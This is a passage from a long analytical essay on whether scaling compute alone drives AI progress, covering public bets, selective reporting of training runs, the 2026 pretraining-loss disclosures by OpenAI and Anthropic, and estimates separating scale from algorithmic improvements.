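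In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids and one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving any of these problems by 2040. But the judges may not count the solution as the discovery that Brundage needs. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians had learned little from it, so it may not have shifted any paradigm.

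The origin of the ideas is also disputed. According to Fortune (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a very similar solution to part of the problem. They had used AI models to complete an approach that two other mathematicians pioneered. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

The $1 million cost limit could matter too. Pollak's newsletter summary of OpenAI's announcement reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, and that formalizing the proof took another 17 hours. The work would fit within the limit only if output cost less than about $7.70 per million tokens, before counting the text that the agents read.

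Creative work is harder to judge. The post *hurtling through 2026* scores its own forecasts, including one about progress in AI-written games. Two AI models used as judges agreed that no AI had yet turned a one-paragraph prompt into an original game that offered ten hours of play and was as good as one of the author's favorites. They thought an easier version of the forecast had probably come true, because some games on sale advertised that AI had made almost everything in them. The author suspected that people had intervened more than the forecast allowed. Judges of the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks will face the same difficulty, since a finished book does not reveal how many drafts a human editor rejected.

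Skeptics have done badly in bets about mathematics. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt has conceded a 2025 bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Like Barnett's and Besiroglu's concessions, this is good evidence that informed skeptics underestimated AI progress, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from scale.

### What each bet can show

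None of the three bets restricts the training budget or method. Marcus and Brundage's cost limit applies to doing each task, not to training the model. Like the wager on image prompts, the three bets allow any system that exists by the deadline.

| Bet | Nearest version | If the optimists win | If the skeptics win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Task, but tied to a date instead of a scale | Benchmark scores or spending rose quickly | Progress was slow, perhaps because spending was |
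| Offer to Musk | General-intelligence, with a date but no budget | AI can do three difficult tasks, by whatever method | AI needs more time, more compute or new ideas |
| Marcus and Brundage | General-intelligence, with a date but no budget | AI is close to general by these standards, by whatever method | At least three tasks are still out of reach, possibly only the prizewinning ones |

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) credits recent progress to continued gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software that turns models into agents. These bets therefore have the same weakness as forecasts tied to dates.

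Either result would be weak evidence about whether scaling up present methods is enough for AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that Brundage has a 40 percent chance of winning if it is enough, and a 30 percent chance if AGI needs new methods, since laboratories may still find some of them in time. A win for Brundage would then favor the view that scaling is enough by only 1.3 to 1, and a win for Marcus would favor the opposite view by less than 1.2 to 1. Either result could still reasonably change minds about how soon AGI will come.

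### A bet that would test sufficiency

A better bet would fix the method and let only the scale change. These terms are one possibility:

1. **Method.** At signing, a laboratory deposits a complete description of its current training recipe with a neutral auditor. It covers the architecture, the optimizer, the sources of data and the share of compute for reinforcement learning. Afterward, the laboratory may change only the amounts.
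2. **Budget and date.** The laboratory trains models with 10²⁶, 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2032. If it never trains the largest, both sides get their money back.
3. **Test.** After training ends, outsiders write 400 digital work assignments, 20 from each of 20 occupations. Each takes a skilled professional about a month, and professionals succeed on about 80 percent. The graders do not know whether a person or a model did the work.
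4. **Working conditions.** Every model gets the same tools, and running it may cost no more than a professional's pay for the same assignment. It may not train another model to do the work.
5. **Result.** The optimist wins if the largest model succeeds on at least 75 percent of the assignments overall and at least half in every occupation. The skeptic wins if it succeeds on less than 60 percent overall, or less than a quarter in any occupation. Anything else is a draw.
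6. **Faults.** If the largest model's loss misses the predicted curve by more than an agreed margin, the laboratory may look for a fault and repeat the run once. The second result stands.
7. **Payment.** The skeptic pays the optimist $1,000 at signing. If the skeptic wins, the optimist pays back $3,000. After a draw, the optimist returns the $1,000.

The pass mark is slightly below the professionals' 80 percent to allow for luck. If a model had an 80 percent chance of success on every assignment, the optimist would win the bet about 98 percent of the time. Ignoring draws and interest, the optimist should accept if the chance of winning is above two thirds. Someone who believes AGI is imminent would not expect to wait long for the money.

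Sarma and colleagues describe the view that present systems may be unable even to invent the architectures that AGI needs. The ban on training another model exists because of this view. If the largest model invented a better architecture, that would be strong evidence against the view, but a successor built with that architecture would not show that the original method was enough.

If the largest model passed, that would verify the general-intelligence version of the scaling hypothesis for this method, at least for digital work. If it failed, that would refute only the claim that 10²⁹ operations are enough for this method, and the smaller models' scores would help to interpret the failure. The optimist would have some reason to ask for another tenfold increase if scores kept rising with scale, as in 10, 20, 35 and 55 percent, but not if they levelled off, as in 40, 43, 44 and 44 percent.

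If a dollar bought 10¹⁹ operations by then, the largest run would cost $10 billion, the scale at which Sarma and colleagues expect informative evidence. At 20 tokens per parameter, and with all the compute used for pretraining, the model would have about 29 trillion parameters and need about 580 trillion tokens. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032 language models will use up the high-quality public text written by people. The recipe would therefore have to include a way to generate or reuse data, and the laboratory would have to choose that method at the start.

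Both sides will most likely get their money back. A laboratory that kept its methods fixed until 2032 would fall behind its competitors, so it would have little reason to spend $10 billion on the experiment. A cheaper bet could stop at 10²⁷ operations, but if the model failed at that scale, the optimist could still say it was too small. Either bet would also need a laboratory willing to open its training records to the auditor, because outsiders could not otherwise check that only the scale had changed.

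## Unpublished training runs and evidence only a few laboratories can see

Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they decide which results anyone else sees. A laboratory would therefore have to open its records to settle any bet on scaling alone, or most disputes about the largest models.

### Why outsiders can't repeat the largest runs

Researchers usually separate luck from a real effect by repeating an experiment. The compute for one frontier run costs about $500 million, so five repeats with different random seeds would cost $2.5 billion. Public experiments are far smaller. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training recipes from 2019 to 2025 in runs of at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. The startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it reached about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth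 of 10²⁶, for roughly $4 million.

Small runs can also predict large ones poorly, because some methods give large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university that tested it at the smaller size would see little reason to adopt it.

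Even the companies have too few GPUs to spare for a control run at the largest scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them. Training a second model for comparison at the same time would have left at most about 100,000 for customers and other research.

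Publishing the results can also put a laboratory at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that releasing the company's loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He still released the figures, in a year when they were favorable to the company.

### How selection distorts a trend

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models average 50 points on a test at 10²⁵ operations and 60 at 10²⁶. Individual runs scatter around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If laboratories announce only the runs at or above the trend, the average announced run beats it by

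5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4 points

The table shows how large the gain from ten times the compute would look under different rules about what becomes public.

| What becomes public | Average at 10²⁵ | Average at 10²⁶ | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Only runs at or above the trend, at both sizes | 54 | 64 | 10 |
| Every small run, but only large runs at or above the trend | 50 | 64 | 14 |
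| Every small run, but only large runs below the trend | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Every small run, every good large run and half of the bad ones | 50 | 61.3 | 11.3 |

If laboratories use the same rule at every size to choose which runs to publish, the published line is too high but has the right slope. The slope is wrong if the rule changes with size, which it probably does, since papers report small runs by the hundred, whereas a company considers each large one as a product. Suppose this makes the published gain from small runs to large ones 4 points too high. If the small runs used a tenth of the compute and the true gain was 10 points, the published gain would be 14, an overstatement of 40 percent. The percentage error is smaller over a longer range. If the small runs had used a thousandth of the compute, the true gain would be 30 points and the published one 34, an overstatement of 13 percent.

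The announced runs also vary too little, with a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 5, so a reader would think scaling is more reliable than it is.

Leaks can produce the opposite error, as in the fourth row, because an employee whose company's new model met expectations has no news to give a reporter. In a mix of announcements and leaks, the two errors may roughly cancel, but outsiders don't know the proportions.

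Selective announcement can also make an on-trend result look disappointing. Someone who estimated the trend from announced runs would expect the next large model to score 64, so a model that scored 60, exactly on the true trend, would seem to have fallen short.

### Orion, later GPT-4.5

The reports that started the debate of late 2024 were mostly leaks. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's Substack, quotes the main ones. The Information, a technology news site, cited OpenAI employees who thought the improvement in the company's next model, Orion, was "far smaller compared with the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4". One employee said Orion might not beat earlier models at coding and might cost more to run. Three unnamed sources told Reuters of delays and disappointing results at several laboratories.

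Reuters also had a named source in Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but the direct quotation is milder: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." As the newsletter points out, Sutskever's company had much less money than its competitors, so it suited him if money mattered less.

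Marcus inferred that the unreleased models were less powerful than the scaling laws had predicted, but the laws predict loss, and nobody reported a loss for these models. A smaller jump than last time also isn't surprising if the increase in compute was smaller. GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times GPT-3's compute, while Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at about ten times. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, the second jump should be half as big as the first.

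In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Orion was GPT-4.5, so outsiders could compare the rumors with a product. The rumor about cost was right, as OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was better at coding than rumored. In OpenAI's launch figures, it solved 38 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 31 percent for GPT-4o, though o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 61 percent.

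A loss figure came only in late 2026, after OpenAI had published the losses of its base models (models before post-training) on a held-out sample of its own code. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, from the Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), compares these losses with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss, in nats per token | Capability index |
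|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

The bigger pretraining run lowered the loss and raised the index by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

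Whether GPT-4.5's published loss of 0.876 was on the predicted curve depends on constants that OpenAI has not published. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Suppose that ten times the compute shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by 30 percent. With a floor of 0.80 nats, the curve predicts 0.877 for GPT-4.5, almost exactly the published figure. With a floor of 0.60, it predicts 0.817, and GPT-4.5's loss was much higher than that. Later OpenAI models went below 0.80, which makes the higher floor less plausible, but they may have been trained on different data, which can lower the floor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* may therefore be right that GPT-4.5 was in line with scaling laws, but outsiders can't confirm it.

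OpenAI never presented GPT-4.5 as a failure of scaling. Altman warned at its launch that it was giant and expensive and, because it wasn't a reasoning model, wouldn't "crush" benchmarks. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that developers had only put pretraining on hold while they collected cheaper gains from reasoning. Consistent with this, the publication Transformer reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

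The published losses fit McGrew's account too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. The employees of 2024 were right that something had slowed down, but many readers wrongly concluded from their accounts that pretraining would bring little further improvement.

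### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. It had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active (used to process any one token). If it trained on the 30 trillion tokens Meta reported for its Llama 4 data, it needed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

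In May *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Some staff doubted it had improved enough on earlier versions to justify release. In July *The New York Times* reported that Meta's new superintelligence group had discussed abandoning the model. Meta published no loss curve and no technical account of the problems.

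The research firm SemiAnalysis, also working from outside Meta, blamed the way Behemoth was trained, including a change partway through in how the model assigned tokens to its specialist subnetworks. If that is correct, the auxiliary assumption of sound training failed, and Behemoth is poor evidence about what its compute could have achieved.

Reports of "disappointing" models run together several of the outcomes that Lang's list keeps apart.

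| Case | Bent loss curve | Weak task gains | Poor economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on several laboratories, late 2024 | Suggested only by Reuters' paraphrase of Sutskever | Reported by unnamed sources | Plausible, but without figures |
| Orion, released as GPT-4.5 | Unknown, though the loss did fall | Better than GPT-4o, worse than cheaper reasoning models | Strong evidence, from its price and early withdrawal |
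| Behemoth | Unknown | Reported by unnamed sources, against Meta's own early scores | Suggested by the staff's doubts about releasing it |

### Mossel on claims that nobody can check

Secrecy also affects the evidence about what finished models can do. In *The Refutability Gap* (2026), the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that claims of humanlike reasoning or scientific discovery by language models fail Popper's standard because refuting them requires information that companies withhold.

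| Obstacle | Why it matters | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsearchable training data | The "discovery" may be in the data already, perhaps in another language or formulation | Publish the data with an effective search tool |
| Changing models | Even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment after an update | Publish the training algorithm and the resulting model |
| Missing transcripts | Readers can't tell how much the scientist supplied through prompts or earlier chats | Publish the full interaction |
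| Missing failures and comparisons | Readers can't tell how often the model failed, or what the same people would have done without it | For claims of greater efficiency, list the people, their effort and the main resources |

Mossel stretches Popper's term somewhat. "This model found a new proof" is falsifiable, because it would be false if the proof was already in the training data, but the data needed to check is on a company's private servers. "Some amount of compute is enough" would remain irrefutable even if every server were open. The difference matters little in practice to a reader who can't refute either claim.

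The four obstacles also vary in importance by case. Nobody seriously suspects that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was already in web text, unnoticed, so the objection about novelty is weak there. The objection about transcripts is much stronger, because people disagree about how much Alpöge's guidance contributed. For a minor lemma, the objection about novelty could easily be the stronger of the two.

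Unreported failures matter most for the scaling hypothesis. If a laboratory announces that its model solved ten open problems, the result is much less impressive if the model attempted 1,000 than if it attempted 12. If a larger successor solves 20, it may be better, or the laboratory may have tried twice as many problems. Mossel describes this bias clearly, but none of the proposed rules explicitly requires a list of failed attempts. A public list of problems, fixed before the model starts, would do more to correct it.

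Requiring full disclosure would also exclude nearly every frontier model, since the companies won't publish their weights and data. A less demanding remedy is to let an independent auditor search the data and rerun an archived copy of the model. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

### Projects that publish their logs

Some projects already disclose most of what Mossel asks for. The research group EleutherAI released 154 saved stages of each of its Pythia models, along with the training data in the order it was used. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes the data, code and training logs of its OLMo models. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word, but it would miss paraphrased or translated passages, which are the ones that worry Mossel.

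Training logs are useful because they record why a run went wrong. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times. When the loss shot up, as it did several times, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Someone who saw only a disappointing final loss might have concluded that the scaling law had failed.

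Marin goes further and describes its experiments publicly before running them. This removes most of the selection problem, because the public can see when a run fails. Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2 percent. That is better evidence for the loss version than a company's announcement of equal accuracy would be, because the public would have known if the forecast had missed. These open runs are limited in size, however, with Delphi using 10²³ operations and OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model about 10²⁴.

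Companies occasionally publish useful curves too. Magic plots held-out loss against compute for four model sizes trained with one recipe. It measures loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. On private code, the models labeled 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ had losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194, so the improvements were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. On research papers and mathematics, the last improvement was also less than half the one before it.

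That looks like a bend, but the labels are probably rounded. Magic says that matching DeepSeek's best open model, which also scored 0.202 on code, took about half of GPT-3's compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the third model used that much and the others match their labels, the last increase in compute was about sixfold instead of tenfold, which would explain part of the slowdown. Readers would need the exact figures to settle this, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts don't give them enough information even to raise the question.

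### The loss figures of late 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its own pretraining losses in an article replying to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the article. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, its chart runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

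Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, laboratories could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

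Evidence from outside the laboratories supports the complaint that loss doesn't reflect much of a model's capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on the machine. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov also gives an example of how loss could be gamed. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

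These objections don't prevent the figures from testing the loss version, which concerns only loss. But both charts plot loss against dates rather than compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's data but wanted to see "the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". Suppose loss falls by 0.05 nats with each tenfold increase in compute. A company that kept compute constant for three years and then raised it thirtyfold within a year would publish a chart with a flat line followed by a drop of 0.07 nats, even though the relationship between loss and compute had not changed.

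Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. The unexciting explanation proposed in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used idle computing power. gw offers this as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as an established fact. If it is right, better methods and more compute arrived together, so the faster fall in loss doesn't test a curve for either.

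The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample is code, so a company could lower its model's loss by putting more code in the training data, without using more compute. Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens contained 10 percent more text on average, a model that predicted text equally well would have a higher loss per token, for example 1.00 instead of 0.91, and the chart would hide real progress.

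Anthropic's one public clue about compute comes from Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, who wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, often much less. Vladimir Nesov notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Those are the most informative models for testing the curve. Nesov, who makes careful estimates of this kind, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks the true figure was probably much lower. Misjudging compute by a factor of three or four is enough to make a model that fits a curve appear well off it.

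The figures refute the claim that pretraining loss had stopped falling for good. They can't yet confirm or refute a curve, because neither company has stated one. OpenAI's forecast of further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 belongs to the new-abilities version. It is nearly impossible to refute because it doesn't specify the abilities.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next large model until January 2027. Before the run starts, it could give an outside group such as METR the planned compute, the held-out text, the losses of the smaller models, and a predicted final loss with a margin of error. The group could keep all of this confidential and announce only whether the actual loss fell within that margin.

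## Separating the effect of scale from the effect of better methods

An accurate forecast of pretraining loss would confirm that one company's loss curve had held. It still wouldn't show how much of the finished model's ability came from scale, because from one frontier model to the next, a laboratory typically uses more compute and also improves the data, changes the architecture, does more reinforcement learning and lets the model reason for longer.

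Progress alone neither confirms nor refutes the general-intelligence version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score on a test rises by 10 points a year while training compute grows fivefold a year. Crediting each 10-point gain to the extra compute fits the data just as well as crediting it to a year of research. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need models that break the pattern, such as a new design trained with little compute or an old design trained with a lot.

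### Effective compute

Researchers usually separate the effects of scale and better methods by converting improvements in methods into equivalent increases in compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, with "software" including data as well as algorithms. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

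Suppose a laboratory trained its last model with 10²⁵ operations and trains the next one with 10²⁶, using new methods that reach any given score with a third of the compute. With the old methods, it would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to build an equally good model. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of

10 × 3 = 30

The factors for scale and better methods multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum. Scale's factor of 10 has a base-10 logarithm of 1, and the factor of 3 from better methods has one of about 0.48. Scale therefore contributed 1/1.48, or about 68 percent, and better methods about 32 percent.

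*From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates the two effects for the whole field. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute and developers spend about 2.5 times as much, so the compute in the largest training runs grows roughly fourfold. Better algorithms raise the growth of effective compute to about tenfold a year, which the paper describes as a conservative estimate.

### How fast methods improve

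Estimates of the efficiency factor are very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year and cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year. Scale would then account for 47 to 70 percent of the progress. Epoch AI's best guess for software is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. On that range, scale's share could be between 29 and 70 percent.

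One way to estimate the factor is to pick a score and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The estimate can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5¹², or more than 200 million. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems, but researchers who do this have usually assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of one well-known estimate, argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine.

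Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress is weaker evidence when the estimates measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three sources in which the required compute or cost halves every six to eight months. Two are about training, while the third is about the price of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation, where developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

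Distillation also distorts estimates of how much better methods contribute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches an older one trained with 10²⁵, but the newer model learned from a teacher trained with 10²⁶. The tenfold gain then depended on the teacher's scale, which a comparison of the first two models leaves out.

Better data is another case where scale and method are hard to separate. In their small-scale experiments, Patel and Han found that data improvements from 2019 to 2025 made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while improvements to the model and its training made it 3.7 times as efficient. The work on models probably helped mainly by making very large runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits. Their experiments were too small to measure that benefit, so they don't conclude that this work mattered less. The data gains came mostly from better filtering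 of the same web pages, which is a method, though the supply of pages to filter must eventually run out.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The arithmetic so far assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. If it saves more in larger runs, there is no unique way to divide the credit between scale and method. In this invented example, a laboratory gains 30 points by moving from the top left score to the bottom right one.

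| | Original compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 60 |
| New method | 52 | 80 |

If the laboratory had scaled up first, scale would have added 10 points and the new method 20. If it had changed the method first, the method would have added 2 points and scale 28. The Shapley value is one convention for dividing the credit. It averages the two orders, which gives scale 19 points and the method 11, even though 18 of the 30 points required both changes.

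Real methods seem to behave like this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They swapped individual components of small models and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the changes they tested made training only about 8 times more efficient.

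They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, over a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated a combined efficiency gain of about 3,360 times from all the improvements they considered. The switch to transformers and Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train on more data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger runs.

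This extrapolation is very long, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training one takes about 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale in the conclusion. But even a weaker version of the result would make "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous, because the rate would depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

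*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model of how this could mislead. Economists often estimate technological progress as whatever growth the measured inputs don't explain, and AI researchers do the same when they assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose capability is really

min(A, T) × T

so that good algorithms are wasted without enough compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. If T rises to 100, capability is 10,000. A researcher using the standard formula would conclude that algorithms had become ten times better, although nobody had invented anything. (The paper also suggests that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing.)

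### How much scale explains at the frontier

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives scale the most credit. It relates scores on a broad multiple-choice test to training compute, release date and developer for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation among all the models, but 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, while the compute used to train the top models grew almost 5,000-fold.

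The 5,000-fold increase in compute may be too high. The best early model in the paper's comparison was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, and the best late one was GPT-4.5. If the 5,000 refers to these two, GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than ten times what Karpathy's comparison with GPT-4 implies. If compute grew 350-fold instead, it would still account for about three quarters of the combined growth in compute and shared efficiency.

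The result is good evidence that the best models of early 2025 were good largely because they were trained with more compute. It is weaker evidence about later models, because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out reinforcement learning and inference. Their data also end just as reasoning models were becoming dominant. Methods mattered more for reaching a low score on the same test, where the compute that major developers needed fell 50-fold.

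### Ord's analysis of reasoning models

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much of reasoning models' improvement came from reinforcement learning itself and how much from using more inference compute. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point. Reinforcement learning had also let Sonnet 3.7 reason up to 30 times longer. Ord used its scores at several reasoning lengths to estimate how well it would do with as few tokens as the earlier model. He attributed any remaining advantage to reinforcement learning itself and the rest of the gain to inference compute.

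| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the split was about even. Ord's method is more careful, but it has the same problem as the invented table above. Longer reasoning helped because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use it, and the comparison doesn't include the old model with 30 times as many tokens. The figures are a good guide to what the gains cost, since a company pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, but a less certain guide to what caused them.

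Later that month, Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it about half as much, from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more. Other researchers had estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the step between GPT generations, takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

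Developers could ignore the compute used by reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord expected the gains that need little extra compute to end at about that point.

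His exchange rates depend heavily on one kind of contest and on charts with no numbers on their compute axes. They also reflect the methods of 2025, and Epoch AI cites research in which better reinforcement learning algorithms made the curves steeper.

### Whether pretraining had stalled

Ord had also written that pretraining had "stalled out". When a reader objected, he separated three things that people confuse: the scaling law, the growth of pretraining compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. He thought the law might well hold without a kink. But he estimated that growth in compute for frontier models had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. He also thought each tenfold increase was worth less than before, perhaps because models had already trained on all the books and had only material like Reddit comments left.

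The scaling law is the loss version of the scaling hypothesis, and the practical value of more compute is close to the returns version. The growth of compute is a fact about spending, so a slowdown in it can't be evidence against any claim about what compute does.

Drawing on Nesov's estimates, the reader replied that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had been too small to show much, and that the hardware for a full 100-fold step would arrive only between 2028 and 2030. On this view, the scaling of pretraining had temporarily paused, and reinforcement learning was the one-time boost.

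Later evidence favors a temporary slump, a possibility Ord had left open. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of progress came from post-training. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, which fits the sharp fall in loss Cotra and Denain found from February 2026.

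Pachocki goes further, describing most other techniques as "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with Ivanov's finding that open models kept improving even when their base models predicted text no better. But the two stages also depend on each other. Beren points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own, since a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from.

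### The mathematics results of 2026

The most dramatic progress to explain is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

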